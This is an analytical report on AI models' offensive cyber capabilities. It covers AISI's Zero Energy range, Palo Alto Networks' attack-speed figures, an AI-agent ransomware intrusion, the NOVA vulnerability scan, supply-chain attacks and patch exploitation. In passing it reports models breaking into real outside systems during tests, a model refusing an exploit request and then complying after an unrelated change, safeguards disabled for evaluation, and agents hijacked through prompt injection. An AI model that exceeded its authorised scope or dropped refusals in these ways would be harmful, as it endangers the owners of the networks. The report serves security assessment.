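AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported that two models had already solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to find weaknesses that the builders did not know about.

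Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has separate areas for office work, administration and research, and software on individual computers automatically detects and blocks suspicious activity. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research area, with no other guidance.

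Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical failure cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both less than most companies would have to pay a penetration tester for one day.

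This test is much stronger evidence for the "autonomous operator" claim than anything Palo Alto Networks published in May, though it concerns newer models. A person set the goal, and the model did everything else. The test didn't include choosing the victim or profiting from the break-in, so it doesn't show that AI can run a whole attack in Oswal's sense.

The test also did not fully cover breaking in, because a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI had meant them to break into outward-facing computers first. The models still had no passwords or other credentials. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

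Some of the other caveats matter more than others. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, one of Windows' built-in protections was switched off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. Many real networks have worse problems, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many of them.

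The absence of human defenders matters more. Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. A typical run lasted 15 hours or more, which would give an alert security team a long time to notice and cut off the attacker. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. That seems reasonable, since many smaller organizations have nobody watching their networks at night.

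AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, which an attacker using the public versions would have to get around. These safeguards may work inconsistently. Buntz reported that Mythos Preview refused Cloudflare's request for an exploit against live systems, then agreed to the same request after an unrelated change in its environment.

A perfect score on one network doesn't mean these models can break into anything. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, also tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built around real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed at more than 60%.

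Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

### New attacks, familiar techniques

Palo Alto Networks qualified its warning by saying that the models had found new attacks but no new techniques, a distinction that depends on what counts as a technique. A technique is a general method, such as tricking someone into revealing a password or feeding a program more data than it has room for. An attack applies one or more techniques to a particular target. A burglar who finds a loose cellar window in a building has found a new way into that building, but climbing through windows is an old method. The company's example of three linked flaws could likewise be a new attack, even if every step in it was familiar.

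The limit helps defenders because security software and staff look for signs of known techniques. Unit 42 made this argument in April, writing that defenders know how attackers work and what evidence they leave behind. On that view, existing defenses can still work if they react quickly enough and cover the whole network.

The Zero Energy results make the limit less certain. Help Net Security reported that the models did their own security research and devised new techniques when they met obstacles. AISI wrote that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had led to this kind of behavior.

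"New" could mean that the models invented methods no security researcher knew, or that they worked out known kinds of methods for themselves and adapted them to an unfamiliar network. AISI's description clearly supports the second, weaker reading. Supporting the first would require comparing the methods with what researchers already knew. Palo Alto Networks based its statement on the models it had tested by May, so it may not hold for models released since.

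Zero Energy also can't show whether such techniques would be harder to detect. The models got past the automatic protection, but the test had no human team, which might have recognized the intrusion from other signs.

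## How quickly an AI-assisted attack can unfold

Palo Alto Networks' 7 May post put the time from an attacker's first access to exfiltration at 25 minutes. That figure is older than the models in the warning. It almost certainly comes from a laboratory simulation that Unit 42 had published by February 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Unit 42's records of real intrusions, the fastest thefts have sped up but the typical one has not. The AI-run attack that the company described in most detail in 2026 took just under ten hours.

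### What the clock measures

Unit 42 measures the time from when an attacker first gets into a network to the confirmed theft of data. This excludes preparation, so an attacker could spend a month looking for a way in and still record a time of 25 minutes. The exclusion matters for the May warning because Mythos stood out for its skill at finding and linking flaws, and much of that work happens before an attacker gets in.

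To prevent the theft, defenders have to notice the intruder and shut them out within that interval. Suppose a security team takes 40 minutes on average to detect an intrusion (its MTTD) and another 30 to respond (its MTTR). It will usually stop a thief who needs two days, but a thief who needs 25 minutes will finish before anyone notices.

Many organizations are far slower than this imaginary team. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2025* put the time attackers spent inside a network before discovery at seven days in 2024, down from 13 days in 2023 and 26.5 in 2021. In 2024, the median time from intrusion to data theft was about two days. A victim that needs a week to notice an intruder loses its data even at that pace, so faster attacks mainly hurt organizations that were quick enough to stop the slower ones.

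Responding can still help after data is stolen, because many attackers also lock the victim's files. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), attackers locked files in 78% of the extortion cases Unit 42 handled in 2025 and stole data in 57%.

### The history of the 25-minute figure

Palo Alto Networks had published the 25-minute figure by 21 November 2024, in *Unit 42 Predicts the Year of Disruption and Other Top Threats*, as a forecast of how low the time to exfiltration would fall in some incidents during 2025.

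Three months later, Unit 42 reported the forecast speed as a test result. It had simulated a ransomware attack with generative AI at every stage and cut the time to exfiltration to 25 minutes, though it noted that these were "lab-based results". The forecast may have drawn on an early run of the same simulation, but Palo Alto Networks did not say so. The company repeated the result on 14 May 2025 in *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework*.

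Some of the company's marketing then dropped the qualification. De Angelo (2025), in *The Ransomware Speed Crisis*, wrote that some attacks finish in as little as 25 minutes, and linked to the 2024 forecast as the source. In January 2026, the web page for Palo Alto Networks' *The 25-Minute Ransomware Attack* (2026) claimed that ransomware attacks "now complete" in that time. The February 2026 incident response report, however, again attributed the number to a simulation.

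The 7 May post listed the 25-minute figure, without a source, among findings from "our testing and review", just below the names of Mythos, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. It also used the figure to justify a single-digit target for response times. Readers could easily take the 25 minutes for a new result, and Digital Today reported it as one of the threats seen in tests of those models.

It would be quite a coincidence if a new test with much stronger models had also taken exactly 25 minutes. In April 2026 the company's Unit 42 described a newer test of Zealot, a team of AI agents that stole data from a cloud database after a single short instruction. Zealot took two to three minutes, according to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*, a summary of a Dark Reading article, so it can't be the source of the 25-minute figure.

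Zealot's conditions were also very favorable, because Unit 42 had planted the weaknesses and the agents started on a machine inside the environment. Staff sometimes had to step in when an agent fixated on an irrelevant target, and those runs presumably took longer than three minutes.

The 25-minute figure shows that models available by early 2025 could help complete a whole attack that quickly in a laboratory. It doesn't measure what Mythos added or how long a real attack takes. Unit 42 did not publish which models it used, how well the simulated network was defended, how many attempts it made or how much its own experts contributed. Newer models might well beat 25 minutes under the same conditions, so the figure isn't necessarily too alarming.

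A day before the warning, Palo Alto Networks' *39 Seconds* (2026) gave an even shorter time from first access to exfiltration, 39 seconds. It credited Unit 42's research but did not describe the case. A minimum like this can come from a single unusual incident, such as an intruder landing directly on a poorly protected file store. The post also claimed a "400-times" increase in exfiltration speed within a year. Unit 42's data show a fourfold increase, so the author probably meant 400 percent.

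### A hundred times faster than what?

Unit 42's simulated attack took 25 minutes, compared with two days for the median intrusion it had investigated. That is about 115 times faster, consistent with Unit 42's claim of about 100 times.

But the comparison is between a simulated attack and the median of many real ones. Real attackers sleep, work on several victims at once, and may wait for a weekend when nobody is watching. Much of the two days may have been idle time, which a simulation leaves out whether or not it uses AI. To measure what AI contributed, Unit 42 would have needed to have the same people attack the same network without AI.

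The speed gain is much smaller when the simulation is compared with quick attackers. The fastest quarter of thefts in 2024 took up to 285 minutes, about 11 times as long as the simulation. In 2025, the fastest quarter took up to 72 minutes, about three times as long. Unit 42 also described how a criminal group, Muddled Libra, deceived a help desk and took control of a highly privileged account within 40 minutes. Unit 42 did not mention AI in describing that case.

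The company was careless about the starting point too. In 2024 it forecast that attacks would become over 100 times faster "in just three years", but that gain is measured from the two-day figure for 2023, only two years before the year being forecast. Measured from the nine days of 2021, the gain would be about 518-fold. De Angelo mixed the two comparisons, describing a fall from nine days to 25 minutes as a hundredfold acceleration.

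### Times in real intrusions

The company's posts often call the nine days and two days averages or means. Unit 42's *Today's Attack Trends* gives both as medians, meaning that half of the thefts took less time. The distinction is important because a few intruders who stay for months could raise a mean considerably but would barely affect a median. Unit 42's annual reports give these figures:

| Year | Median time to exfiltration | Fastest quarter of cases | Share under one hour |
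|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 days | under 15 hours | – |
| 2023 | 2 days | – | – |
| 2024 | about 2 days | within 285 minutes | 19% |
| 2025 | 2 days | within 72 minutes | 22% |

The median had fallen sharply to about two days by 2023 and has stayed there since. In early 2025, Unit 42 still described criminal use of generative AI as in its early stages, so AI is unlikely to explain most of the fall. Attackers had other ways to speed up, including renting ready-made ransomware.

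The fourfold acceleration that Palo Alto Networks advertised in February 2026 applies only to the fastest quarter of thefts, which took up to 285 minutes in 2024 and up to 72 minutes in 2025. Fewer cases changed than that ratio suggests. In 2024, 19% of thefts took less than an hour and 25% took up to 285 minutes, so the share that took up to 72 minutes was between 19% and 25%. In 2025 that share was 25%, an increase of at most six percentage points.

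The share of data thefts that took under one hour rose by only three percentage points. Unit 42 handled more than 500 major incidents in 2024 and more than 750 in 2025. A difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five, even if every incident had involved data theft. The mix of victims who call Unit 42 can also change from year to year. It is plausible that attacks are getting faster, but two years of data aren't enough to establish a fourfold trend.

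The fastest 25% of thefts took up to 72 minutes, and 22% of all thefts took less than an hour. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), a blog summary, says attackers needed 72 minutes "in the fastest cases", which makes 72 minutes sound like the shortest time.

The summary also put the change under a heading about AI compressing the timeline. Unit 42 had found signs of AI in some investigations, such as scripts that looked machine-written and ransom negotiations in an unusually uniform tone. But it did not report times separately for attacks with and without AI, so its figures can't show how much of the acceleration AI caused. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, a later discussion of the report, threat intelligence director Andy Piazza said his team had not yet seen a meaningful shift in capabilities from AI. His colleague Richard Emerson was more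 concerned and described an AI agent that, though not fully autonomous, had worked through every stage of a ransomware extortion operation.

All these figures end in 2025, before Mythos. For 2026 there are individual cases but no comparable statistics yet.

### An intrusion in under ten hours

On 2 September 2026, Cruz and colleagues at Unit 42 described a ransomware attack in which a human criminal used AI agents against a company's network. In less than ten hours, the agents mapped the company's internal systems, collected passwords from its code and gained the highest level of administrative control. They also obtained keys to its cloud services, which let the attacker run further operations on the company's AI systems at the company's expense.

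The attacker used more than 50 techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how intruders operate, but did not need a new zero-day, or secret software flaw. The company had left passwords and access tokens in its code, and these provided much of the access that might otherwise have required an expensive zero-day. The attack was fast because agents read each result and immediately moved on to the next task, which is a different skill from finding subtle flaws.

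Part of this account comes from the attacker, who told Unit 42 during the ransom negotiations that they had used frontier models and agent software built for attacks. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, since a frightened victim may pay sooner. But the investigators also found requests going to several frontier models at once, files that agents used to pass notes to each other, and scripts that they judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. This evidence makes it fairly certain that AI agents took part. The investigators did not name the models, so the case doesn't show whether the attacker needed anything as capable as Mythos.

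It is harder to judge how autonomous the attack was. Cruz and colleagues wrote that the attacker had breached the network "autonomously", but the caption to their diagram describes the human as setting the objectives and making the consequential decisions. By that description, the agents carried out an attack that a person directed. At the attacker's request, the agents also left behind an 80-page audit of the company's security, which lists dozens of weaknesses they had exploited. Unit 42 confirmed that the document exists but did not report checking each entry.

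The agents tried to plant hidden ways back in by changing the files that set up the company's cloud systems. Branch protection, which blocks changes to important code unless they meet certain conditions, stopped them. This did not end the intrusion, because the agents secured other ways to return. But branch protection didn't depend on anyone noticing the attack in time, so it is useful however fast an intruder moves.

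Agents may also be easier to recognize than human intruders. Cruz and colleagues wrote that agents leave characteristic traces, and Dekel and Fakterman found distinct traces in the campaigns they described in November. To prevent a theft, a security team or its software must detect these traces within hours.

Ten hours is not especially fast compared with Unit 42's own data. It is 24 times the 25 minutes in the May warning and more than eight times the 72 minutes for the fastest quarter of thefts in 2025. The company did not say when in those ten hours the first data left the network, so the time to exfiltration was probably shorter. But the attacker did an unusual amount in that time. A thief can steal a single folder quickly without AI, but taking over a company's code, passwords and cloud systems normally takes a skilled team much longer than ten hours.

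### Ten days or two weeks of human work

Unit 42 has given two estimates of how long the same work would have taken before AI. Sam Rubin, who leads the division, told reporters at least ten days, as Kapko reported while the investigation was still under way. Cruz and colleagues estimated around two weeks. Kapko also wrote that the attacker had exploited 50 applications, but the investigators counted more than 50 techniques. The investigators' version is safer to rely on because they published it under their own names and matched a sample of the techniques to the catalogue.

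News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026) repeated the comparison of ten hours with two weeks in October and described the ransom case separately. The figures match so closely that they probably come from the same intrusion, not a second one.

An attack lasting ten hours would be 24 times as fast as one lasting ten days (240 hours) and about 34 times as fast as one lasting two weeks (336 hours). Counting only working time, two weeks of eight-hour weekdays is 80 hours, so the attack would be only eight times as fast. The difference between eightfold and 34-fold comes from nights and weekends, when human teams stop and agents keep working. If Rubin meant working days, his ten days are the same as two weeks, and the estimates agree.

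Clock time matters more to a defender. An attack that begins at eight in the evening can be over by six the next morning, before the day shift arrives, whereas a two-week intrusion gives staff ten working days to notice something. For an attacker deciding how many victims to take on, the hours of skilled labor matter more, and that saving could be much larger than eightfold. Cruz and colleagues compared the attack to a coordinated effort by multiple red teams, groups of experts who simulate attacks. If that meant eight people working for two weeks, the agents replaced 640 hours of expert labor. Unit 42 did not say how many people the red teams would include, and no human team has repeated the attack for comparison.

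## Open-source code and employees' AI tools as ways in

Palo Alto Networks pointed to two ways into a network that companies tend to overlook: open-source code inside the products they buy, and AI tools that employees run on their own computers. Events in 2026 supported the first concern, and the company's own customers were among those harmed. The company offered no evidence for the second, and there is little independent data on it.

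### Open-source parts in commercial products

Anyone may read and reuse open-source code, and commercial developers build much of it into their products because that is cheaper than writing their own. Unit 42 noted in April that nearly all commercial software contains some. Banks, phone companies and utilities run on the same open-source libraries, according to *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter from Akrites, a Linux Foundation initiative to get flaws in such code fixed. A company can therefore depend on a project that nobody on its staff has heard of.

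PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, showed in October how this happens. The management page of a Palo Alto Networks firewall runs on PHP. *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (Zorz, 2026) reported on 22 October that the flaws affected every version of PAN-OS and that no fix was available yet. PHP's developers had released their fix the day before, but firewall customers had to wait for Palo Alto Networks to build it into PAN-OS. Cisco and Fortinet were still checking their own products.

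Attackers broke in on 23 and 24 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that they took over 25 firewalls and management servers in four countries by combining PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux, another open-source component of the firewalls. Unit 42 confirmed the findings. Palo Alto Networks listed its fixes for the Linux flaw in its *PAN-SA-2026-0015 Security Bulletin* (2026), dated 25 November. Four days earlier, it had published an advisory on how two critical flaws in NGINX, an open-source web server, affected its products.

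Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that the same PHP flaws had not led to any compromised WordPress sites by 30 October, even though WordPress openly runs on PHP. The security company Hacktron explained in *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* that attackers have to adapt the exploit to each target. So a vulnerable component does not make every product that contains it equally easy to attack. Customers could also reduce the risk by restricting access to the management page. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell erreicht Palo-Alto-Firewalls* gives the flaw's severity in PAN-OS as 9.2, or 5.2 if the customer lets only one dedicated machine reach that page.

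### Source code and compiled code

Programmers write source code that people can read, with descriptive names and comments. A compiler turns it into instructions for a processor and usually discards the names and comments, which makes the program's purpose much harder to work out. Companies that sell closed software typically ship only the compiled version.

In April, Unit 42 found that frontier models were strong on source code but only marginally better than public models on compiled programs. It concluded that open-source software faced the greater immediate risk. Unit 42 gave no figures, and the comparison doesn't show how well the public models did. If they were already good at reading compiled code, the small improvement wouldn't mean that closed software was safe.

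A company that keeps its source code private can use a model to search it for vulnerabilities, while most attackers have only the compiled program. Open-source maintainers lack this advantage because attackers can read the same code, and Unit 42 pointed out that many projects have few maintainers with little time. But closed software has the advantage only for code the company wrote itself. Palo Alto Networks could keep its own part of PAN-OS private, but anyone could search the open-source PHP inside it.

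Withholding the strongest models also gives open-source code only limited protection. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) reports that in April the foundation, which hosts open-source projects for cloud computing, was already finding flaws by using widely available commercial models.

Unit 42's finding applies to the models of April 2026. AISI found that models' security skills were improving quickly, so newer models may well have narrowed the gap between how well they handle source code and compiled code.

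### What NOVA found

Unit 42 tested the risk to open-source code on a much larger scale over the summer. Zou (2026) reported in *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* on 4 August that a system called NOVA (Network and Open-Source Vulnerability Analyzer) had searched 3,915 open-source projects in two months and produced 14,090 confirmed findings. Only 85 matched flaws already in public records.

"Confirmed" means that a finding passed NOVA's validation stage. Much as in Microsoft's MDASH system, some agents try to refute each suspected flaw and others try to trigger it. NOVA runs the triggering test in a clean environment so that leftovers from earlier attempts can't affect the result, and a person then reviews the finding.

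Such a stage can remove many mistakes. When OpenAI ran a similar search on the Linux kernel in October, it could reproduce only 1,700 of 2,300 suspected flaws, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Zou did not report how many of NOVA's suspected flaws failed this stage. A flaw that passes may still not matter in practice, because the program may never receive the malicious input it mishandles. The program's maintainers are usually the best judges of that.

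NOVA's total works out at 3.6 findings per project, but hardly any group of projects was close to that average:

| Language or ecosystem | Projects | Findings | Findings per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| Java | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| Ruby, Python, Lua, Perl and other | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |
| C and C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2.0 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |

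The first four groups contain 82 projects, about 2% of the total, but account for 57% of the findings. Many of these are large web platforms and server programs, while the Go and JavaScript projects include thousands of small packages. The table is therefore weak evidence of which language is safest, because it mostly reflects the size of the projects that Unit 42 picked.

A flaw in a small package can do a lot of damage because other software depends on the package. Zou counted 1,280 flaws in such packages and 4,141 "downstream exposures", cases in which an application's own code could reach a vulnerable package. For 2,776 of the exposures, NOVA triggered the flaw from the application. Zou called both the flaws and the exposures "findings" and did not say clearly whether the exposures are part of the 14,090. If they all are, NOVA found just under 10,000 separate flaws, and a single patch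 to a package could resolve several findings.

Only 8% of the findings were of types that fuzzers catch well, such as memory errors. Many of the rest were logic errors, such as failing to check a user's permissions. This fits Klarich's observation that models understand what an application is for. But the 8% also depends on the choice of projects, because memory errors mainly affect C and C++, and only 39 of the projects were in those languages.

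Zou took the 85 public matches as a sign that many organizations were scanning the same code, and thought it reasonable to assume that attackers were too. It is, but 85 matches in 14,090 are weak support. Public records also leave out flaws reported privately, so maintainers may have known about more than 85. Duplicate discoveries reported elsewhere are better evidence. In *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, Poireault (2026) reports that Christopher Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer, estimated that 30% of the thousands of reports he had received were duplicates. Hackaday reported in November that the team behind OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, had also seen different researchers rediscover flaws that AI tools had already found.

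### How severe the flaws are

Under version 3.1 of the CVSS standard, 28.6% of the findings were rated high or critical. Under version 4.0, 39.7% were. The company's summary used the higher figure, rounded to 40%.

Both versions start the "high" category at 7.0, but they calculate scores differently. Version 3.1 uses a formula that combines ratings for the difficulty of an attack and the damage it causes. Version 4.0 sorts flaws into groups that experts ranked by severity, then adjusts the score within each group. A flaw that lets any logged-in user read all of a system's confidential data but not change it typically scores 6.5 (medium) under the older version and 7.1 (high) under the newer one. NOVA found many flaws in access control, so this shift probably explains part of the difference. Scores can also fall. Zorz reported that a PHP2Shell flaw scored 9.8 under version 3 but 9.2 under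 version 4.0.

Neither share measures how many of these flaws attackers will use. Hackaday noted that developers and researchers had registered roughly 95,000 CVEs in 2026 by mid-November, but only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. At that rate, attackers would use about 30 of NOVA's 14,090. The real number could be higher, since the list includes only flaws that somebody has noticed attackers using.

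### Differences between models

Palo Alto Networks had said since May that different models find different flaws. Zou gave the first numbers, from a comparison of models on 14 projects. The best model found 235 confirmed flaws, 185 of which no other model found. The weakest found 139, including 93 that no other model found.

These numbers support using more than one model, but they don't prove that the models have different strengths. A model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so a second run of the same model would also turn up some new flaws. Zou did not report how much one model's results vary between runs. The models disagreed most on large projects, but that would also happen if there were many flaws and each model found a more or less random subset of them.

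The small overlap between the models' findings suggests that the pool of flaws is large. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The fewer marked fish they catch, the higher the estimate. The best model found 235 flaws and the weakest found 139. No other model found 93 of the weakest model's flaws, so the two had at most 46 in common. By the same method, the 14 projects contain at least 235 × 139 ÷ 46, or about 710 flaws, and these two models together found fewer than half of them. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the models search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find.

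Nearly every model Unit 42 evaluated, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could find real flaws. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after release or monitor how people use it, so restricting Mythos cannot stop attackers from searching open-source code with AI. But this finding doesn't show how well the open-weight models performed, because Zou did not give separate results for them. NOVA's harness also directed them. Zou wrote that a single model, simply told to look for vulnerabilities, produces too much noise and can miss entire types of flaw.

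Exploiting a flaw is a separate skill from finding one. Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt the PHP2Shell exploit to a new target in hours. The open models it tested failed, but it expects the gap to narrow. The attackers who broke into the firewalls in October had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but investigators had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

### How many flaws have been fixed

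Palo Alto Networks does not appear to have published how many of NOVA's findings maintainers have received, accepted or fixed. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) pointed out that the company had not named any affected project, published a CVE or given the dates of its reports. A Palo Alto Networks press release on 19 August (2026) repeated the figure of more than 14,000 flaws, again without giving the number fixed.

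The company has good reason not to name projects with unpatched flaws, but it could publish a count of fixes without identifying those projects. The security firm Trail of Bits publishes such a count in *Issues found*, which covers its own AI-assisted search of 70 codebases. At the time, the firm had reported 2,036 potential bugs. Projects had adopted fixes for 466, and fixes for another 213 were awaiting a decision. Zou compared NOVA with OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, which helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities between 2016 and August 2023. The comparison favors NOVA because the OSS-Fuzz figure counts flaws that developers fixed.

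No maintainer seems to have publicly assessed NOVA's reports either, and many may not have received them by August. Zou said Unit 42 was reporting the flaws through Akrites and other organizations, but Poireault wrote two weeks later that Akrites would not start accepting automated reports until September.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Robinson said the main problem with AI-generated reports used to be worthless ones, but since the spring it has been the number of genuine ones. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said its security inbox now receives roughly 70 messages a month, up from about nine. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May because researchers using the same tools kept reporting the same flaws. NOVA found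 an average of 161 flaws per PHP project, so Unit 42 alone could send one of those projects more reports than OpenSSL's security inbox now receives in two months.

Akrites plans to merge duplicate reports, help write patches and, according to the Linux Foundation, take over critical packages that nobody maintains. It also keeps flaws confidential until a fix is ready. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, doubts that this still makes sense, because a flaw that a language model can find is not really secret and confidentiality may delay the fix. The duplicate reports support his point about secrecy. But attackers still have to find a confidential flaw, and publishing it would reveal it to all of them at once.

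### Attacks through trusted suppliers

NOVA looks for mistakes by honest developers, but attackers can also plant malicious code in software that companies already trust. Palo Alto Networks called the result an "inside-out" attack in its April guide. In the apartment building, this would be a burglar hiding in a crate that the caretaker ordered and carries inside. The burglar gets past the locks and starts out in the middle of the building.

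The guide's examples were attacks on LiteLLM, which passes requests to different AI models, and Trivy, which scans software for security problems. Both tools may handle passwords or access keys, so they are valuable targets. The company argued that the rush to deploy AI had made the problem worse because businesses often protect their AI components poorly. Unit 42 predicted more large-scale attacks like these on open-source projects.

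Two cases from November fit parts of that prediction. Someone slipped code that steals login details into two releases of Microsoft's official Python framework for building AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This is close to what the guide described, since developers who installed those releases would have brought the malicious code in themselves. In the other case, an attacker added malicious code to scripts from Optimizely, a company that helps businesses test versions of their websites. Hackaday reported that the code reached the sites of 178 organizations, including the BBC, CNN and HSBC, where it stole visitors' payment card numbers, among other things. That attack mainly affected the sites' visitors rather than the organizations' internal networks.

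Both cases show how widely the effects of compromising one supplier can spread. They do not establish that such attacks have become more common or that frontier models make them easier.

The usual advice to update quickly gets accidental flaws fixed sooner, but it also means installing any release that contains planted code sooner. Unit 42 recommended both automatic updates and a "cooling-off" period before installing new versions, but did not explain when to use each.

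### Every desktop a server

The May post's last claim was that local AI agents make every desktop "effectively a server". A server acts on requests from other machines, while an ordinary desktop mostly responds to the person using it. An AI agent on an employee's computer may take instructions from a chat app or another program, use the employee's files and logins, and keep working after the employee has gone home. Companies normally keep lists of their servers and monitor them closely, but they may not know that an agent is running on someone's laptop.

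The comparison is useful but too broad, because only some agents accept connections from other machines. Agents that only send requests can still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Training does not reliably prevent this. Help Net Security described a university study in which agents became easier to hijack in three of four tests after training on a larger set of such attacks.

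Palo Alto Networks listed the claim among the findings of its "testing and review" but cited no test, survey or incident. It did not report how many employees run local agents, how many of those agents are reachable from other machines, or how it knew that "most organizations" cannot see the code their employees produce. The company stood to gain from the claim because it had recently acquired Koi, which its April guide called "a necessity" for securing computers that run agents.

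There is little independent data. Snyk's *openclaw*, a page in the security company's vulnerability database, lists flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Several are high-severity failures to check permissions, a common type of flaw in server software. So at least one popular agent has had the kind of weakness implied by Palo Alto Networks' comparison. The list does not show how many businesses use OpenClaw or whether attackers have exploited any of the flaws. No public survey seems to have measured how many workplace computers run such agents without the employer's knowledge.

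## Attacks on flaws after their patches were published

Attackers began exploiting one of the flaws in Palo Alto Networks' May batch four days after the company announced it, and ransomware groups were using it by June. The company credits frontier AI with finding the flaw, but the security teams that investigated the attacks did not report that the attackers had used AI.

### The patching dilemma

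Attackers can compare the patched version of a program with the old one to see what the developers changed, and the security advisory identifies the affected product. Customers who have not yet installed the patch are therefore often in more danger after the announcement than before it.

Vendors would not solve the problem by keeping quiet. If a vendor leaves a flaw unpatched, someone with a similar AI model may find it. If the vendor ships the fix without an advisory, attackers can still compare the two versions, and customers have no reason to hurry. Vendors can avoid this dilemma only in software they run themselves, where they can install the fix before telling anyone, though they don't always do so. When Palo Alto Networks published its advisory for CVE-2026-0257, the flaw that attackers later used, it was still upgrading customers of its cloud service Prisma Access on a schedule.

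Finding dozens of flaws at once makes matters worse, because customers have to fix them all while attackers need only the most useful one. In his June interview with Das, Anand Oswal predicted a "vulnerability deluge". He said that regulated industries in particular cannot patch quickly, and that for some devices in manufacturing and healthcare it is "next to impossible". A factory may have to stop production to restart a controller, and a hospital can't switch off a monitor while a patient depends on it. Regulated companies often have to test and document a change before they make it. Palo Alto Networks' *Redefining Network Security for the Frontier AI Era* (2026) points out that one neglected device may expose the whole network.

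Patching takes less work than the number of flaws suggests, because one update can fix several. Church, for example, described a single PAN-OS hotfix that covered four CVEs. The time it takes depends on the number of separate updates, which will grow as more vendors scan their products with AI.

Zou went further in August, writing that the patch window "has collapsed" and that attackers do not need the newest models to turn a patch into an exploit. That may be true, but the NOVA project measured how quickly AI finds flaws, not how soon attackers use published ones, so individual cases are better evidence.

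### From medium severity to ransomware

CVE-2026-0257 is a flaw in GlobalProtect, the part of the company's firewalls that lets employees connect to the office network remotely. The flaw lets strangers connect without a valid login. It affected only customers who had turned on an optional feature and set it up in a particular way.

In its post of Wednesday 13 May, Palo Alto Networks wrote that attackers were not exploiting any of the flaws in the batch, and no evidence has emerged that this was wrong at the time. Rapid7 (2026), a security company that monitors its customers' networks, dated the first exploitation to Sunday 17 May, so Palo Alto Networks' customers had two full working days to react. A second wave followed on 21 May. Damage was limited at first. In eight out of ten affected Rapid7 customers, the firewall accepted the false login but the attackers did not open a full connection.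 Rapid7 saw no sign that they had moved deeper into any network.

On Friday 29 May, Rapid7 published a technical analysis and a script for testing whether a firewall was vulnerable. The same day, Palo Alto Networks raised the flaw's severity score from 4.7 (medium) to 7.8 (high). That afternoon, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) added it to the government's catalog of exploited flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reported that federal agencies had until Monday 1 June to deal with the flaw.

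Attacks increased the next day. Arctic Wolf (2026), another security company, saw successful logins on hundreds of devices in Europe and North America. It noted that the increase followed the release of working exploit code and that the logins resembled those Rapid7's script produces. The script probably helped attackers as well as defenders, although the higher score and the government listing would have drawn attention to the flaw anyway.

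Arctic Wolf's *Cookie Crumbles* (2026), published in July, describes several June break-ins that began with this flaw and ended with Qilin, ransomware that its makers rent to other criminals. Some attackers encrypted files quickly and stole nothing, while others stole data first. On 19 October, Unit 42 (2026) reported that both Qilin and a second ransomware group, Inc, were trying to exploit the flaw. Unit 42's investigations since early June had covered 11 sectors, including healthcare, manufacturing, government and utilities. CISA's catalog also linked the flaw to ransomware when Rescana (2026), a company that tracks security risks at suppliers, checked it on 22 October.

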